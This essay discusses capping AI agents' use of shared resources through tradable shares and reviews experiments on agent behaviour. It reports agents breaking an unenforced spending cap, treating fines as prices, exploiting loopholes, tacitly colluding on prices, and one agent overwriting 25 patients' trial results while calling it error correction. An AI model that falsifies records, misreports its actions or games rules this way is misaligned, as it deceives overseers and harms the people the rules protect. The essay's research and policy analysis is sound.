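Clean air doesn't fit this scheme well. In a 2024 exchange, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Chris Lakin suggested that "clean water" and "clean air" would probably need separate specification. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who had about £50 million of UK government money for AI safety research, agreed. Smoke enters the lungs by the same route as clean air, so a test for unusual boundary crossings may miss it. Consent is also a poor test, because the atmosphere can't give it and asking everyone downwind would be impractical.

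Robert Nozick faced this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a line around each person that others may not cross without consent. Taken strictly, this forbids driving, lighting a fire and even breathing out, because some of the air one person exhales enters another's lungs. Nozick accepted that banning all pollution would rule out too much, and suggested permitting activities whose benefits exceed their costs. Peter Railton explored the difficulty further in a 1985 essay on pollution and risk. A strict line would forbid almost everything people do, but if small crossings are allowed, we need some other way to decide how many.

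A commenter on the 2024 exchange asked much the same question ("Is the CO2 from my breath okay?") and proposed building AI systems to match the boundaries the law already protects. Where a government has set a cap, those boundaries include shares.

### Fifty agents and one lake

Suppose a lake can absorb 100 units of waste a year, and 50 AI agents each release 3. The total of 150 ruins the lake, but no single agent's waste makes the difference, because the total would still be 147 without it. The lake could absorb the waste of 33 agents, so there are 17 too many, but nothing determines which 17.

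Suppose an authority gives each agent two shares, each allowing the release of one unit. An agent only has to check that it holds a share for every unit it releases. It doesn't need to know how many other agents there are or how much the lake can absorb. An agent that needs to release 3 units can buy a share from one that can manage with 1.

| Rule | Waste per agent | Total | Effect on the lake |
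|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 150 | 50 units too many |
| Cap of 100 | 2 | 100 | within its capacity |
| Cap of 130 | 2.6 | 130 | 30 units too many, though every agent complies |

Tradable shares give an AI a definite limit, but the limit protects the lake only if the authority sets the total low enough. With a cap of 130, the agents overload the lake even if they all obey their limits, much as governments' combined quotas have depleted mackerel.

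Such a limit is still useful. Because it is a number, a programmer can make the agent's software check it before the agent releases anything, and a public registry lets other people check it too. If scientists find that the lake can absorb only 100 units, the authority can cut each agent's shares from 2.6 to 2 without retraining any AI.

Another of Critch's ideas is that an AI should have a scope as well as a goal. The scope is the limited set of things it may use or affect to reach the goal. Critch compares this to an electrician, who may enter your house to fix the wiring but may not send emails from your account. An agent's shares could be part of its scope, limiting how much of the lake it may use for the job.

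### How AI agents treat a shared resource

Most experiments on this question build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In the fishing version, five copies of a language model share a lake. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish breed. If the stock falls below 5 units, the fishery collapses permanently. Most models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs.

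In some runs, the researchers added a sentence telling the agents how much each of them could take before the resource would shrink. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording. Like a system of shares, the sentence divides the sustainable total among the agents, but an agent may ignore it.

Models have improved much since 2024, but more recent ones can still exhaust a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model draw electricity from a common reserve that partly refilled each round. They told each agent to keep its own supply going, said nothing about protecting the reserve, and did not let the agents communicate. When total demand was no more than the reserve could replace, the agents preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% higher, they requested an average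 of 1.21 times the most it could replace in a round, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

The agents also harmed themselves by failing to preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested agents would have preserved it if they had cared enough about later rounds. This is encouraging for caps, because a limit that kept the reserve productive would have served the agents' own goal.

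Limits also have to cover the most powerful agent. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a game in which four agents draw on a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. Together they can safely take $60 a round, but each may take $30, so the individual limits add up to twice the safe total. Five of the six models reported in detail still kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, so they must have held themselves well below their limits.

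Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much as it liked. Four of the six models now never lasted the 12 rounds, and only GPT-4o always did. Across eleven models, adding a dominant agent lowered the survival rate by up to 87.3%. This shows that the other agents' restraint does little good if one agent is exempt. It doesn't test what happens when one agent buys most of the shares under a fixed total, because the king had no cap.

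In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that took effect if a majority voted for them. Catch limits were the most popular kind of proposal, and 35% of them passed. When fish were plentiful, the chance that the group got through 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

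When the fishery shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, making laws hardly helped. Each of the five agents needed 7 units, so 28 was exactly enough for four. Equal shares would have given each agent 5.6, too little to live on without savings. The agents often proposed expelling someone but almost always voted it down when the ballot named the person to be expelled. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised its success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents could support one another instead of choosing whom to expel. A cap can limit the total catch, but people still have to decide what happens to those whose share is too small.

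### A spending cap that nothing enforced

In the closest experiment to the 50-agent example, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which one customer asked five AI agents in turn for compensation. The agents worked in support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each could pay the customer once, and could approve up to $20 without asking anyone. Company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but five payments of $20 would come to $100.

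The cap was in an employee handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. Agents also had reasons not to look. Giving customers money raised the agents' satisfaction scores, and one check of past payments took six minutes, when the target for a whole case was six to ten minutes.

The agents broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs across ten models, and in 47 of those 48 they broke it with payments that were individually permitted. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already reached the limit. The billing agent read the total and paid another $10, then the service recovery agent read the new total and paid $15.

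In about two-thirds of the 48 runs, the agent that broke the cap could already see how much the others had paid. It acknowledged the cap only once. Many of these agents may have been unaware of the rule rather than indifferent to it, since the agent that broke the cap had searched the company's policies in only one run in eight. Stronger pressure made the problem somewhat worse. The pattern of permitted payments found in 47 of the runs occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure.

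Ma and colleagues then used other AI agents to find the fault and change the company's controls. In 20 new runs with one model, which was itself unchanged, the total never went over $40.

Tradable shares could also fix this. The company could divide the $40 into five shares of $8, let agents transfer what they don't need to each other, and have the payment software refuse any payment above an agent's balance. An agent that wanted to pay $15 would need $7 from other agents. Nobody would have to find the handbook or add up old payments. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, and none of the experiments on shared resources described here gave agents tradable shares of a fixed total.

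*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also favours enforcement from outside. It considers a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for using online services, and warns that an agent designed to hold back will quickly lose out to others that don't. It proposes monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences, much as in a well-run fishery.

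### Fines and loopholes

An agent that knows about a limit may still break it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models buy toner for a company under an environmental rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Across all the conditions, the models obeyed the rule between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

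When the rule was a plain command that mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed. Researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still obeyed every time, but compliance fell to 48% for Gemma 4 and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. Like the parents at the Israeli day-care centres, some models seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

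Cap-and-trade deliberately puts a price on use. An agent should be free to compare the price of another share with the cost of cutting its waste, but it should not compare the fine for releasing waste without a share with the money it would save by not buying one. The American sulfur program guarded against this by fining companies for excess emissions and also deducting the excess from their future allowances. For an AI, software that blocks any release not covered by a share would be even safer, where practical.

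Falsified records are a more serious danger. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but found only 30 eligible. It overwrote the test results of 25 others and described this as correcting errors. An agent in charge of a chimney monitor could falsify emissions readings in the same way.

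The rate of serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Companies have since released newer models, which won't necessarily behave better. When Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, the rate had risen in four product families and fallen in five.

An AI could also defeat a cap without falsifying anything. It could take floodwater that no meter records, or look for offset projects whose baselines produce the most credits for the least change. An AI planning a factory that would emit 200,000 tonnes a year might instead propose ten plants on separate sites, each emitting 20,000 tonnes, to stay below the 25,000-tonne threshold of California's carbon market. People already look for such gaps, but an AI could search far more rules and sites than a company's lawyers can. Regulators would have to close gaps faster, or AI systems would have to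 be built not to exploit them.

### AI agents as traders

Trading is supposed to lower the cost of meeting a cap, but AI agents may not be especially good at trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studies double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Human traders in these auctions usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand. Language-model agents did so less reliably.

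AI traders might also keep prices artificially high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power producers whose bidding programs learned by trial and error. The programs weren't told to collude and couldn't see each other's bids, but in some cases they learned to keep profits above the competitive level, with signs of tacit collusion. For example, the researchers checked whether the other producers temporarily cut their prices to punish one that started competing harder. High profits alone didn't prove collusion, and some cases lacked the other signs.

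In the lake example, poor trading or collusion would raise the cost of meeting the limit, since agents that badly need a third share might not get one. As with market power among companies, the total would still be 100 units unless the authority loosened the cap in response to high prices.

### A cap on AI's own computing

Cap-and-trade could also limit the resources that AI itself uses. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the electricity that companies use to run their models for customers. They leave out training, because they fear that limiting it would harm research. Allowances would be free, to prevent leakage, and companies could bank or trade them. Each company would get

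allowances = computing done × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the electricity that an efficient company uses for each unit of computing. The assistance factor lets a regulator favour, for example, clean energy. Suppose the benchmark is 0.9 and the factor is 1. A company that does 100 units of computing gets 90 allowances, and if it later does 200 units, it gets 180. This rewards efficiency but doesn't cap the total.

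Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under their scheme. In their model, a company's best amount of computing falls from

(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

Here a is the cost of a unit of computing, b is the market price of the right to use one more unit, and k describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company halves its computing.

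But Montgomery's proof treats the company's free allowances as fixed, while the proposed formula makes them grow with its computing. If the company exactly meets the benchmark and gets its new allowances immediately, each extra unit of computing brings the allowance it needs. The unit then costs a, as it did before, so the company has no reason to do less computing. Basing allowances on the average of earlier years would delay and reduce this reward but not remove it.

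A fixed total would solve this problem, but it would also raise the objections, discussed by Bornstein and Bedi, that regulation slows growth and that countries need unrestricted AI for their security. If the aim is to reduce carbon emissions, capping power stations seems simpler. That cap would also cover training, and a data centre running on wind power would need no allowances for its electricity.

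### The share or its purpose

In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would help the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal draws on the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever the employer wants. Such an AI running a European cement works would refuse to emit without allowances. It would have no such limit in a country with no cap, and under the cap of 130 it would lawfully help to ruin the lake.

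*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A cap handles this problem better than most laws do, because a limit of 100 units stays at 100 whether 50 agents share it or 5,000. The paper also raises the harder question of how to get an AI to obey both the letter and the spirit of the law.

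An agent achieves very little by acting alone on the purpose of the cap. Suppose one agent in the lake example has good evidence that the cap should be 100 instead of 130. If it uses 2 of its 2.6 shares and sells the rest, someone else uses them and the total stays at 130. If it retires the rest, the total falls only to 129.4, and its owner has paid for a benefit that nobody will notice.

It could also be dangerous, because an AI allowed to use less than its share when it thinks the cap is too loose might later decide that the cap is too strict and use more. The agent that altered patients' records also had an explanation for what it did. It therefore seems safer to treat the share as a ceiling that an AI may never exceed on its own judgment, and to let the owner decide whether to use less. An AI with evidence that the total is wrong should tell its owner and the regulator.

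An agent should still respect the purpose of the cap and not exploit loopholes. If it pumps unmetered floodwater to get around a river limit, it technically stays within its share but defeats the purpose of the limit. Some cases will be unclear, since drilling a well might be an evasion in one valley and reasonable in another. In those cases the agent should ask, and regulators could publish rulings for other agents to follow.

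A public authority should still set the total, despite the political pressure, because that decision settles how much risk to accept and who bears the cost. AI could help by estimating how much waste a lake can absorb or how many fish are in the sea. But the regulator should choose and pay for the system that makes the estimate. An AI working for a company that holds shares would be subject to the same bias toward allowing more waste as an auditor the company pays.
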